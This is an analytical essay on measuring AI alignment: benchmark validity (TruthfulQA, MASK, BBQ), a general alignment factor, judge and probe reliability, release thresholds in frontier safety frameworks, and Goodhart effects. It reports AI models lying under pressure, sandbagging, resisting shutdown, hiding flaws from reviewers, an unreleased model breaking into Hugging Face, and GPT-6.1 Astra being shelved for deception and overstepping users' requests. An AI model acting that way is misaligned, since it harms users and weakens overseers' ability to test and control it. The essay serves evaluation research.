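Honesty testing shows how construct-irrelevant variance can dominate a score, and how testers can remove some of it. TruthfulQA, published in 2022, contains 817 questions designed to catch models repeating common misconceptions. A well-informed model scores higher than one that sincerely holds those misconceptions, regardless of whether either would lie if it had a reason to. Many developers nevertheless took TruthfulQA for a test of honesty.

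Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how closely safety benchmarks track general ability. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, which was a weighted sum of its scores on 12 capability benchmarks, with the weights chosen to best capture the differences between models. This sum accounted for about 71 percent of the variance in the benchmark scores. They then compared the models' ranking on capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark.

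TruthfulQA scores had a correlation of 0.81 with general ability and 0.83 with the amount of computation used in training. For comparison, a weighted sum that accounts for 71 percent of the variance in 12 benchmarks correlates with a typical one of them at about √0.71, or 0.84. TruthfulQA therefore measured general ability nearly as well as the tests designed for that purpose.

More capable models might also have been more honest, which would produce the same correlation. This is less plausible because they tended to behave worse on other tests. As capability rose, models did worse at resisting sycophancy (a correlation of −0.67) and in MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures that tempt a model to seek power and harm others (−0.50).

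Bias tests have the same weakness. BBQ, a widely used benchmark, asks questions about people from different social groups. In its ambiguous half, the passage does not contain the answer, and an unbiased model should say so. Scores on this half correlated with capability at −0.37. In the other half, the passage contains the answer, and scores correlated with capability at 0.77, as one would expect of questions that mostly test reading. Two years later, Desai and colleagues found that overall BBQ accuracy tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than other bias benchmarks. They add that it is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases.

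Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, set out to separate lying from error. A model is inaccurate when its belief differs from the truth, and it lies when it says something it doesn't believe and means to be believed. TruthfulQA compares what the model says with the truth, which mixes lying with inaccuracy.

Each of MASK's 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The model answers a neutral prompt about the fact three times, and for yes-or-no questions it also answers two indirect prompts. If the answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief. A separate prompt then gives the model a reason to say something false, for instance by having it write a press statement for an organisation that the fact would make look bad. A judge model identifies the answer given in each response, and ordinary code compares the answers. Human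 labels for 150 examples matched the automated results 86 percent of the time.

Ten leading models of the time lied in 27 percent (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 63 percent (Grok 2) of examples. Across 27 models, training compute correlated at 0.87 with accuracy and at −0.60 with honesty. A developer who used accuracy to judge honesty would have concluded that larger models were more honest, although they tended to be less honest on this measure.

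MASK's score also varies for reasons unrelated to honesty. A model with no consistent belief about a fact cannot lie about it, and the benchmark counts such cases as not lying. Suppose a small model has consistent beliefs about half the facts and a large one about 90 percent, and each lies in half the cases where it has a belief. Their lie rates would be 25 and 45 percent, although they are equally dishonest. Larger models did hold consistent beliefs more often, so some of the −0.60 may come from this. Counting only the examples in which a model has a belief would be an easy correction.

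MASK also covers only false statements, not deception by omission, so a model that dodges every awkward question would score perfectly. Some prompts ask for text meant to deceive a third party, and a model that writes it may be too obedient rather than dishonest with its user. Still, the benchmark is a clear improvement because it removed the largest known contaminant from the score and reported honesty and accuracy separately.

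### One general alignment factor

Leaving a behaviour out of a test would matter little if scores on the remaining behaviours predicted it, even if individual scores are contaminated. The best evidence that they do comes from Petrova and Burden, who tested 24 models on their benchmark of 37 behaviours. Models that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on nearly all the others. About 95 percent of the correlations between behaviours were positive, and the average correlation was 0.54.

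Petrova and Burden looked for a common dimension behind these correlations using principal component analysis. This close relative of factor analysis finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. *Safetywashing* used the same method to compute its capability score. Petrova and Burden first rescaled each of the 37 sets of scores to a variance of 1, for a total variance of 37. The first component accounted for 22.28 of this, or 60.2 percent. The second accounted for 7.8 percent, no more than chance could produce.

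Intelligence tests show the same pattern, in that people who do well on one kind of problem tend to do well on others. Psychologists call the common dimension *g*. Petrova and Burden suggest that a few well-chosen behaviours might stand in for alignment in general, and that a model's general score might predict how it handles untested behaviours.

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) offers similar evidence for refusals. It analysed which harmful requests models refused and found one dominant dimension, about seven times as strong as the next. A general tendency to refuse would also explain why different categories on the same benchmark correlated so highly in Khan and Hadfield-Menell's table. It would not explain the privacy results, because it should also raise agreement between benchmarks.

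The general factor explains some behaviours much better than others. A behaviour's *loading* is its correlation with the factor, and the square of the loading is the share of the differences between models that the factor explains. Strategic deception has a loading of 0.963, so the factor explains 93 percent of the differences. Accepting valid corrections has a loading of 0.468, which gives a share of 22 percent. The share is 5 percent for sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on tests, but nearly every model scored close to the maximum on that measure, so there was little variation to explain.

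Self-preservation is the only behaviour with a negative loading, −0.113. In the benchmark's rubric, a model earns the top score on one such scenario by supporting a switch that could terminate it. Taken literally, then, models with better overall scores did slightly worse at accepting shutdown. Petrova and Burden describe the result in one place as if high scorers showed less self-preservation, which doesn't fit the rubric. With 24 models, the true loading could easily be zero or slightly positive. Either way, the general factor explains about 1 percent of the differences in how models respond to shutdown, which a release committee would want to predict.

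The factor may partly reflect capability. Overall alignment correlated at 0.72 with an index of general capability, implying that the two share about 52 percent of their variance. Only 19 models had both scores, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 16 to 78 percent.

Differences between companies could also produce a general factor. The 24 models came from nine providers, and a company that spends heavily on safety may train its models separately for honesty, privacy and resistance to manipulation. Its models would then do well on all three even if improving one trait didn't improve the others. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that similar training across objectives might explain their result.

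The most basic problem is that the analysis included only measured behaviours. Petrova and Burden chose behaviours that a conversation could reveal, and correlations among these cannot show how well they predict behaviours that a conversation would miss. The factor is decent evidence that dropping one of the 37 would usually make little difference. To support the same conclusion about behaviours outside the list, someone would have to measure a few of them by other means and check whether the general score predicts them.

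### What agreement with a judge establishes

Claude Opus 4.5 scored every response in the benchmark, so in Campbell and Fiske's terms there were 37 traits and one judge. If that judge gives higher scores for a careful tone, a careful-sounding model will score better on honesty, corrigibility and every other trait. Teachers make the same mistake when they give a pupil higher marks in both history and biology because of neat handwriting. Style does influence judge models. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite a finding by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant that starting a response with an apology could shift a judge's preferences by up to 98 percent.

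Petrova and Burden compared the Claude judge with people, whose scores it matched well (0.84), and with other models. On about 450 transcripts, its scores correlated at 0.77 with GPT-5.2's and 0.72 with Gemini 3 Pro's. Some judges were harsher than others, but after adjusting for this, Petrova and Burden found almost no sign that Claude favoured Claude models.

These checks are good evidence against favouritism but weaker evidence against a halo effect, because people and other models may also give higher scores to a careful tone. Repeating the factor analysis with each judge's scores would be more informative, and using a different judge for each behaviour would be better still.

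The judge's reasons are a bigger concern. It rarely agreed with people about which failures had occurred, scoring 0.11 out of 1, compared with 0.69 for desired behaviours. The lower figure is rough, but it matters for the general factor because a judge's scores can show that deception and power-seeking go together only if the judge can tell them apart.

Many testers do not report even this much. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveyed 55 papers on testing AI agents and found that 26 gave no measure of agreement corrected for chance. Caban chose the papers deliberately, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field. The correction matters most when one verdict is much more common than the other. If two judges each pick 95 percent of responses at random to call safe, they will agree on 90.5 percent of them (0.95² + 0.05²). Caban also notes that judges who grade the same unrealistic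 simulation may agree perfectly and still measure the wrong thing.

### Generalizing across benchmarks

If one general trait explains most differences between models, the models should rank in roughly the same order on benchmarks from different teams. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six leading models on four benchmarks, covering bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and whether models refuse the right requests. Each model answered directly and through three kinds of scaffold, which produced 60,112 scored responses.

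Gringras used *generalizability theory*, which estimates how much a score depends on the tester's choices, such as which questions, graders or benchmarks to use. A coefficient of 1 means that differences between models would persist if those choices changed, and 0 means that they would not. The combined safety score had a coefficient of 0.251. A developer would need about 48 such benchmarks, instead of four, to reach a respectable 0.8, according to the standard formula for lengthening a test.

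The 95 percent confidence interval for generalizability runs from 0.000 to 0.879. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite the study as finding almost no generalizability, which is too strong, because the upper end of the interval would be very good and six models are too few to tell where the true value lies. Gringras concludes only that the result does not support basing release decisions on a single combined score. That is reasonable, since a developer who relies on such a score ought to show that it generalizes.

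The effect of format is clearer. In a smaller experiment with five models, Gringras gave the same questions with and without multiple-choice options. On sycophancy, the rate of acceptable answers was 19.6 percentage points higher in the open-ended version, and the top-scoring model changed from GPT-5.2 to Claude Opus 4.6. Code scored the multiple-choice answers and a judge model scored the open-ended ones, so either the format or the scoring could be responsible.

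These findings are compatible with Petrova and Burden's. Their 37 behaviours shared a judge and a conversational format, while Gringras compared benchmarks that differ in both. The invented table shows the same pattern, with strong correlations within one method and weaker ones across methods. Confirming this would take a study that measures several alignment traits by several methods in many more than six models.

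### Reading a model's internal states

A good second method should share as little as possible with the first. Researchers can try to bypass a model's words with a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Safety Probes*, tested whether probes that recognise harmful requests also predict unsafe responses. A harmful request doesn't always lead to an unsafe response, because a safe model can recognise the request and refuse it. In one comparison across four families of open models, they scored probes and a pool of judge models by AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probes were better than the judges at recognising harmful requests (0.98 against 0.90), but about equal at predicting unsafe responses (0.83 against 0.84). Someone who validated a "safety probe" on requests alone would have greatly overestimated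 how well it predicts behaviour.

A later experiment by the same team was more encouraging. They trained new probes directly on whether responses were unsafe and tested them on requests not used in training. Before the model had written a word, these probes predicted the safety of its response with an AUROC of 0.983 for a Llama model and between 0.889 and 0.938 for three others. For Llama, the figure was still 0.973 among harmful requests alone, so the probe detected more than a dangerous topic. However, judge models had decided which responses counted as unsafe. The probes are therefore less independent of the judges than they look, and may have learned the judges' mistakes.

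Probe scores also depend on design choices that are not visible in the scores. To build a probe for evaluation awareness, researchers typically compare a model's activations on prompts that announce a test with those on prompts that suggest ordinary use. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, built 36 versions that differed only in the wording of these prompts. Across the versions, the correlation between a model's size and its score ranged from −0.99 to 0.94. Two published studies had reached conflicting conclusions about whether larger models score higher, and both results fell within this range.

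Only 0.8 percent of the variance in the scores came from differences between the models. The main analysis covered four small models from one family, so there may have been little real difference to find. But Noël also calculated how to make the scores more reliable, which is useful for any test of this kind. With a single pair of prompts, the generalizability coefficient was 0.018. Adding unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021, while adding many more prompt pairs could raise it to 0.541.

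## How measurability decides which risks get release thresholds

Even an excellent test can't stop a release unless someone has decided that its result should count. Large developers make part of that decision in advance by publishing frameworks that list the risks for which they set thresholds. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI made measurability a condition for giving a risk a threshold.

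### Five conditions for a threshold

OpenAI limits the framework to severe harm, by which it means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A capability becomes a *tracked category*, with thresholds of its own, if it creates a risk that meets five conditions:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
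- **Measurable:** OpenAI "can construct or adopt capability evaluations that measure capabilities that closely track" how much of that harm is possible.
- **Severe:** there is a plausible account of how the harm could reach that scale.
- **Net new:** people could not already cause the same harm, at the same scale or cost, with the tools available in about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to undo it.

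The second condition requires a good test of capability, though it is enough that OpenAI can build one. A model's tendency to lie would therefore not be measurable in this sense, even if a developer knew to within a percentage point how often the model lies.

"Closely track" is a claim about construct validity, and OpenAI has a procedure for checking it. OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model, with "indicative thresholds", scores chosen beforehand as signs that the model may have reached the real threshold. Its Safety Advisory Group can then ask for slower studies, such as laboratory trials or reviews by outside experts, to check whether the automated tests measure what they appear to measure.

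Three capabilities met all five conditions: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI describes them as areas with "mature evaluations". That description is generous to self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold for self-improvement if its impact equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches Critical if, for instance, it lets OpenAI make a generation's progress in a fifth of the time that took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. A test score can't directly show whether a model has reached either threshold. OpenAI evidently accepted imprecise measurement when it thought a risk was important enough.

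### Why other risks got none

OpenAI put five more capabilities into *research categories*, which have no thresholds but can still trigger a response. It removed persuasion from the framework. The table gives its stated reasons and what it planned to do instead.

| Risk | Stated reason | Planned response |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy (carrying out a long plan, such as a cyberattack, without human direction) | Account of the risk not yet mature | A report on safeguards against misalignment, if the model is High or Critical in a tracked category |
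| Autonomous replication (surviving, resisting shutdown and gathering resources) | Account of the risk not yet mature | Make it a tracked category |
| Sandbagging | Only the general reasons for research categories | Draw out the hidden ability, or assume a cautious upper bound |
| Undermining safeguards (for example by deception or by planting flaws in safety code) | Only the general reasons for research categories | Safeguards that hold up against the behaviour, if the model is High or Critical in a tracked category |
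| Nuclear and radiological | Full study needs classified information, and building a weapon faces large physical barriers | Stronger safeguards, in consultation with the US government |
| Persuasion | Does not fit the criteria, and many of the challenges need solutions at the level of society | Usage rules and investigations of misuse, outside the framework |

OpenAI gives two reasons for putting a capability in a research category. Some capabilities "need more research and threat modeling before they can be rigorously measured". Others cause no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against tracked risks. OpenAI doesn't say which reason applies to sandbagging or to undermining safeguards, and the second would be enough for both. For example, a model that hides its knowledge of biology harms nobody until someone uses that knowledge. So it would be wrong to cite sandbagging and undermining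 safeguards as risks that lack a threshold because they are hard to test.

Nuclear risk is a better example of the effect of measurability. OpenAI treats it as severe but says that nobody can fully study it outside a classified setting. The reasons are still mixed, because the difficulty of getting fissile material affects whether the harm is plausible and is unrelated to testing.

OpenAI already had tests for persuasion when it dropped the risk, and in 2024 it had used them to rate GPT-4o a medium risk. When it explained the decision in 2025, it did not say that it was unable to measure persuasion. It mentioned the framework's definition of severe harm, but not which of the five conditions persuasion failed. A campaign that slowly shifts public opinion might fail the severity condition, because it kills nobody directly, or the last condition, because its effects build up over months. The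 same two conditions would exclude most of the harm that sycophancy does, even if researchers could measure it well.

### Alignment as a claim about safeguards

Honesty and corrigibility have no thresholds in this framework, but alignment can still affect a release. When a model reaches a threshold in a tracked category, OpenAI has to write a safeguards report, which lists the ways severe harm could come about and explains what prevents each one. Where the danger is that the model itself causes the harm, OpenAI can rely on one or more of five claims:

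- The model cannot carry out such tasks on its own.
- It has good values and has shown "sufficiently minimal indications of misaligned behaviors like deception or scheming".
- It follows instructions reliably, and the instructions rule out severe harm.
- People and other AI systems supervise it well enough to catch and stop harmful actions.
- It lacks the access it would need to do harm.

Under the framework, alignment therefore matters only once a model crosses a capability threshold. If a model constantly deceived its users but was mediocre at hacking, biology and AI research, the framework would require nothing of OpenAI, although other company policies might. If the same model became good enough at hacking to count as High, OpenAI would need safeguards against misalignment before using it widely inside the company. It could still proceed without showing that the model was honest, by showing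 that supervision or restricted access was enough. This is defensible, since a deceptive model that is well contained may be safer than an honest one with access to everything, but it means that a release under the framework is not evidence of honesty.

OpenAI also asks for a way to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and a threshold it must meet. As evidence for the claim about values, it suggests testers' attempts to provoke harmful actions and records of past use that show no significant sign of unexpected failures. But it gives no number for "sufficiently minimal", so the Safety Advisory Group has to judge how long a clean record must be.

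### When regulators name the risk first

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, requires every developer who signs its safety chapter to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Developers must also define measurable risk tiers for all four. For other risks, they may use different criteria if tiers don't suit. The Code therefore requires these developers to find a way of measuring the four named risks, whereas OpenAI's framework sets thresholds only for measurable risks.

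The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published in May to explain how it meets the Code and a Californian law, covers all four risks. It also sets a much lower bar for severity, a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It has three tiers for cyber offence, which OpenAI calls measurable thresholds, but none for harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release may deal with these risks better than testing before it. That argument has some force, because an influence campaign depends on thousands of accounts and messages that no test of a single model would contain. The document is a public summary, so the full version that OpenAI keeps for regulators may include tiers for manipulation.

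Loss of control has three tiers, though OpenAI describes all of them as exploratory except where they concern self-improvement. A model reaches the second tier if, among other things, it can reliably avoid detection, for example by planting flaws in software that survive expert review. Testers can measure this by telling a model to hide flaws and counting how often reviewers miss them. If 40 of 50 flaws get through, the rate is 80 percent. But the model hid the flaws because testers told it to, so the rate doesn't measure whether the model is misaligned. The tiers likewise describe only how much damage a misaligned model could do. A model that sandbagged the test would also appear to belong in a lower tier.

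Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI moved persuasion out of its own framework. DeepMind's framework addresses misalignment through levels of *instrumental reasoning*, roughly the ability to work out how to get around human control, which is also a capability. The February 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes the risk that a model sabotages important work. Whether that risk applies depends largely on how much people rely on the model and what it can access, and a developer can establish both without testing the model's intentions.

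Google DeepMind set a threshold for manipulation and OpenAI did not, though both had access to much the same research on persuasion. Because both companies face the same difficulty in measuring manipulation, measurability can't fully explain why their decisions differed.

### What OpenAI changed in 2026

Two events in the summer of 2026 strained the framework. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that Astra had done well enough in preliminary tests that the company could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. It tightened security and, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), paused internal work that did not meet the stricter requirements. Another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during testing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin,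 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring that model because, according to its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

The break-in is evidence that measurable risks may not be under control. Cybersecurity had thresholds and mature tests, but the company still misjudged a model's ability.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment. OpenAI also made monitoring compulsory for training and evaluations that involve tools, on all models at least as capable as a model called Sol. It estimates that monitoring adds about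 20 percent to the computing cost of the monitored activity. The company also wrote, "We now require stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout all of training".

This went beyond the 2025 framework, in which alignment was only one of several possible claims about safeguards. OpenAI did not say how strong the evidence had to be. The update also came after a model had reached Critical, although OpenAI had expected in 2025 to make it before then. The old rule required OpenAI to halt development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August, OpenAI let some Astra training continue under its new security requirements and kept a significant number of other workloads paused. Whether this followed the rule depends on whether those requirements counted as adequate, which could not be determined by testing Astra.

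Six weeks later OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for deception and overstepping users' requests, neither of which has a threshold in the 2025 framework. This is strong evidence that risks without thresholds can also stop a release. But without a published threshold, outsiders can't tell how close the model came to passing, or whether OpenAI would hold back another model with the same scores if a competitor were about to launch.

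The Hugging Face break-in is a good argument for testing alignment before internal use, as OpenAI was doing by November, because the model did harm before it had any customers. Anthropic has also slowed down without a threshold requiring it. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) quotes him as giving security and "the quality of its alignment" as the main reasons.

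### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

On the same day as Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would agree on a series of thresholds and show, before passing each one, that their safeguards were adequate. OpenAI suggested using perplexity alongside other tests to tell when a model reaches a threshold.

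Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each token, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*)

If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4. The perplexity is the reciprocal, 4, which means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would score 1.

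In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should compare models by this number and use it to inform shared safety standards. He published OpenAI's figures even though they help competitors see where the company stands. The measure's advantages are that a developer can calculate it without a judge model and that it comes from the process that gives a model most of its general ability.

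Perplexity still needs common rules. Developers would have to use the same text, which no model had seen in training, and agree on a unit, because models split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models assign the same total probability to a passage, *e*⁻²⁰⁰, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 80. Their perplexities per token are *e*² ≈ 7.4 and *e*^2.5 ≈ 12.2, although they predict the passage equally well. Measuring per character instead would remove the difference.

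Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several. He also quotes a METR employee who doubts that it is exactly the right metric for pacing development but prefers it to computing power, because much recent progress has come from using that power more efficiently.

The proposed measure is the perplexity of the base model, before the further training that turns it into an assistant or agent. If a developer trained one copy of a base model to be honest and another to deceive, both would get the same score. Perplexity can therefore help identify models that deserve closer examination, but it can't be used as evidence in that examination.

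OpenAI wants the first examination to test how well people can monitor a model. An AI-assisted summary of the post, ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), notes that OpenAI did not specify the first threshold or what a developer would have to show to pass. As in the 2025 framework, a measurement of capability determines when developers must provide evidence about safeguards, and people then judge whether that evidence is good enough. Methods for measuring capability are much more developed than methods for assessing safeguards.

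### The defence of measurable thresholds

A release threshold can bind a developer only if someone can measure whether a model has crossed it. Suppose a developer promises not to release a model that is "too manipulative". When the model is ready, the sales team will think it meets this standard, and the safety team may disagree. The promise gives them no way to settle the disagreement, so whoever has more power in the company will probably win. If the developer had instead promised not to release a model that changes the minds of more than 20 percent of participants in a specified experiment, the safety team could point to the result. The developer would also have chosen the number before anyone knew which result would be profitable.

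Astra is the best real example. OpenAI slowed work on an important model because of a measurable threshold, even though the evidence was preliminary. It had already said that it sometimes treats a model as past a threshold when it cannot rule this out. A vague worry about hacking might have led to the same response, but it would have been much easier to argue away.

Measurement matters even more between companies. A developer that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, so each has a reason to slow down only if it can check that the others are too. Developers could compare perplexity scores, though they can't check a rival's sincerity about safety. This is presumably why OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* calls for common measurements and shared reporting of incidents.

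Both short and long lists of thresholds have drawbacks. If OpenAI set thresholds for thirty traits using tests as unreliable as some current privacy benchmarks, false alarms would be common, and managers would learn to ignore them. They might then give less attention to a true alarm about biological weapons.

A measurable threshold lets people notice when a developer breaks a safety commitment, but it does not stop the developer from breaking it. OpenAI's leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, and the company can lower its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without similar safeguards, as long as it says so publicly and stays more protective than the competitor.

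### The objection and the three claims

How dangerous a risk is doesn't depend on how well people can test for it, but a measurability rule lets testability influence how dangerous the risk is judged to be. Suppose tests indicate a 1 percent chance of a severe cyber incident after a release. There is no good test for an equally severe harm through manipulation, and experts' estimates of its probability range from 0.1 to 10 percent, with an average of 3 percent. If safeguards would halve either risk at the same cost, the developer would prevent three times as much expected harm by working on manipulation. A rule that reserves safeguards for measurable risks would direct the money to cybersecurity. It would also give developers a reason not to build a test if they wanted to avoid a threshold. Nothing in these documents suggests that OpenAI has avoided building tests for this reason, and it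 promised to work on better ones for its research categories.

One remedy is to reverse the burden of proof and treat any serious risk as present until the developer can rule it out, but this works only if there is a test for the risk. OpenAI took a similar approach with Astra, and it plans to assume a cautious upper bound where a model may be sandbagging. If nobody can measure manipulation, nobody can rule it out, and the presumption would block every model, including harmless ones. People would soon abandon such a rule or grant exceptions to it, so the defence still holds against this version of the objection.

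A threshold has to be measurable to bind, but a developer can also bind itself with rules that can be checked without measuring the risk. Amodei announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Anyone inside the company can check whether 14 days have passed, and the rule applies however the model scores on alignment tests. A developer could also cap how many people use a new model in its first month, or require a person to approve certain actions. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues for requiring structured safety documentation before a frontier training run continues.

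The frameworks clearly support the claim that deciding by measurable proxies leaves some behaviours without thresholds. OpenAI's 2025 framework has no thresholds for deception, resistance to shutdown or persuasion. The claim is weaker for decisions as a whole, because deception helped to stop GPT-6.1 Astra even though it had no threshold.

The evidence partly supports the claim that the omissions lean in a particular direction. OpenAI defined "measurable" in terms of capability evaluations, and that definition alone makes its thresholds favour what models can do over what they tend to do. The loss-of-control tiers and Google DeepMind's levels of instrumental reasoning also favour capabilities. It is much harder to show that difficulty of measurement caused the omissions, because OpenAI applied five conditions at once to a handful of risks. It also gave a threshold to self-improvement, which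 is hard to measure, but not to persuasion, for which it had tests.

The documents contain almost no evidence on whether these decisions are worse than those the alternatives would produce, because they record rules and a few decisions but hardly any outcomes. Testing this would require comparing the harm that followed releases by similar developers with and without a threshold for a particular risk. Google DeepMind has a threshold for manipulation, which could make such a comparison possible if it and a similar developer without one both published what they found before release and what went wrong afterwards.

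## What selecting or training on the measured part does to the rest

Developers use alignment scores both to choose which finished model to release and to train models to score better. Choosing doesn't change the models, so its effect on an unmeasured trait depends on how that trait already varies with the score. Training changes the model and can also change that relationship.

People often cover both cases with *Goodhart's law*, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made a similar point about monetary policy in 1975. Its popular form is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". This is too strong as a universal rule, so a developer needs to know when it holds. Learner drivers, for example, practise to pass the driving exam, and most become better drivers by doing so.

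### Choosing among finished models

Suppose a developer has *n* candidate models and releases the one that scores highest on a measured trait *M*, such as honesty in short conversations. The developer also cares about an unmeasured trait *U*, such as honesty over weeks of work as an agent. Put both traits on a scale where the average candidate is at 0 and the standard deviation is 1, and assume that they follow a joint normal distribution with correlation *r*. Then

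*U* = *rM* + √(1 − *r*²) *Z*

where *Z* is the part of *U* that has nothing to do with *M*. It averages zero, and because choosing on *M* favours no particular value of *Z*, it still averages zero for the chosen model. So

expected *U* of the chosen model = *r* × expected highest *M* among *n* candidates

With 10 candidates, the expected highest *M* is about 1.54. The table shows what this implies for three correlations. The last two columns sum the traits, assuming they matter equally.

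| Correlation *r* | Expected *U* | Expected *M* + *U* | Expected *M* + *U* if the developer could measure both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | +0.92 | 2.46 | 2.75 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.54 | 2.18 |
| −0.3 | −0.46 | 1.08 | 1.82 |

At 0.6, the developer gets most of the benefit of measuring both traits by measuring only *M*. At 0, the chosen model is no better or worse on *U* than one picked at random, so the developer only misses a chance to improve *U*. At −0.3, the chosen model is worse on *U* than a random pick, but its total is still higher because the gain in *M* is larger than the loss in *U*.

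The total can also turn negative if the unmeasured trait matters more. If *U* matters *w* times as much as *M*, the expected total is 1.54 × (1 + *wr*). With *r* = −0.3, choosing on *M* is worse than picking at random if *U* matters more than about 3.3 times as much. A developer might well give that much weight to whether a model resists shutdown. On average, then, neglecting a trait is harmless if it is unrelated or positively related to the score, and does net harm if the correlation is negative and the trait matters enough.

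These are averages. Even with *r* = 0.6, the model chosen for a single release has about one chance in seven of being below average on *U*.

Petrova and Burden's general alignment factor is encouraging about the real value of *r*, since the 37 behaviours they measured had an average correlation of 0.54, but unmeasured traits may not correlate as strongly. Choosing models for their general ability looks riskier, because Ren, Basart and colleagues found a correlation of −0.67 between ability and resistance to sycophancy. If their models are typical, a developer who picks the most capable of ten should expect it to resist sycophancy about one standard deviation less than average.

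The formula also assumes that the correlation holds among the top scorers. Suppose one candidate in 100 recognises the test and, regardless of how it behaves in real use, gets a perfect score that no other candidate can reach. Such candidates would be too rare to affect the correlation much across the whole pool. But the top scorer would be one of these about 10 percent of the time in a pool of 10 (1 − 0.99¹⁰) and about 63 percent of the time in a pool of 100, so choosing from a larger pool would make the winning score less trustworthy.

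Otherwise, choosing applies fairly mild pressure. The expected highest *M* among 1,000 candidates is only 3.24, roughly double the figure for 10, and developers rarely have 1,000 finished models. A developer who rejects a model, trains it on the cases it failed and tests it again is training on the measurement rather than just choosing.

### Training with a limited budget

Say a developer has 10 units of effort, made up of staff time, computing power and training examples. It puts *a* units into a measured trait and *b* into an unmeasured one. Effort on each trait has diminishing returns, and the value of the result is √*a* + √*b*.

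An even split gives √5 + √5, or 4.47. Putting everything into the measured trait gives √10, or 3.16, which is 29 percent less. Most of that loss comes from moving the last unit to the measured trait. A split of 9 to 1 still gives 4, because the first unit spent on a neglected trait adds the most to the total. A developer who favours the measured trait therefore loses much less than one who ignores the other trait.

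The example assumes a fixed budget, but a new test may persuade a company to spend more on alignment. If the company had been spending 1 unit on each trait and then spent 8 more on the measured one, the value would rise from 2 to 4 and the unmeasured trait would be no worse.

It also assumes that effort on one trait does nothing for the other. Suppose each unit of effort on the measured trait also counts as 0.4 units on the unmeasured one. Putting all the effort into the measured trait then gives the highest result, √10 + √4, or 5.16, compared with 4.88 for an even split. But a developer can't learn how large this overlap is without measuring the second trait at least occasionally.

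### When a fixed wage beats a bonus

Economists worked out the general version of this problem for human workers. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to teach the basic skills on the test.

In the model, an employer wants two kinds of work from an employee but can measure only the first. The employee decides how much effort to put into each, and the employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus of α for each unit of measured performance. If the measurement is exact, the best bonus is

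α = *B*₁ − *B*₂ × (*C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂)

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are the benefits to the employer of a little more effort on each task. *C*₁₂ is how much more costly extra effort on one task becomes when the employee does more of the other, and *C*₂₂ is how quickly effort on the second, unmeasured task becomes more costly as the employee does more of it. The fraction in brackets is how much unmeasured work the employee drops for each extra unit of measured work. The best bonus is therefore the value of the extra measured work minus the value of the work it displaces.

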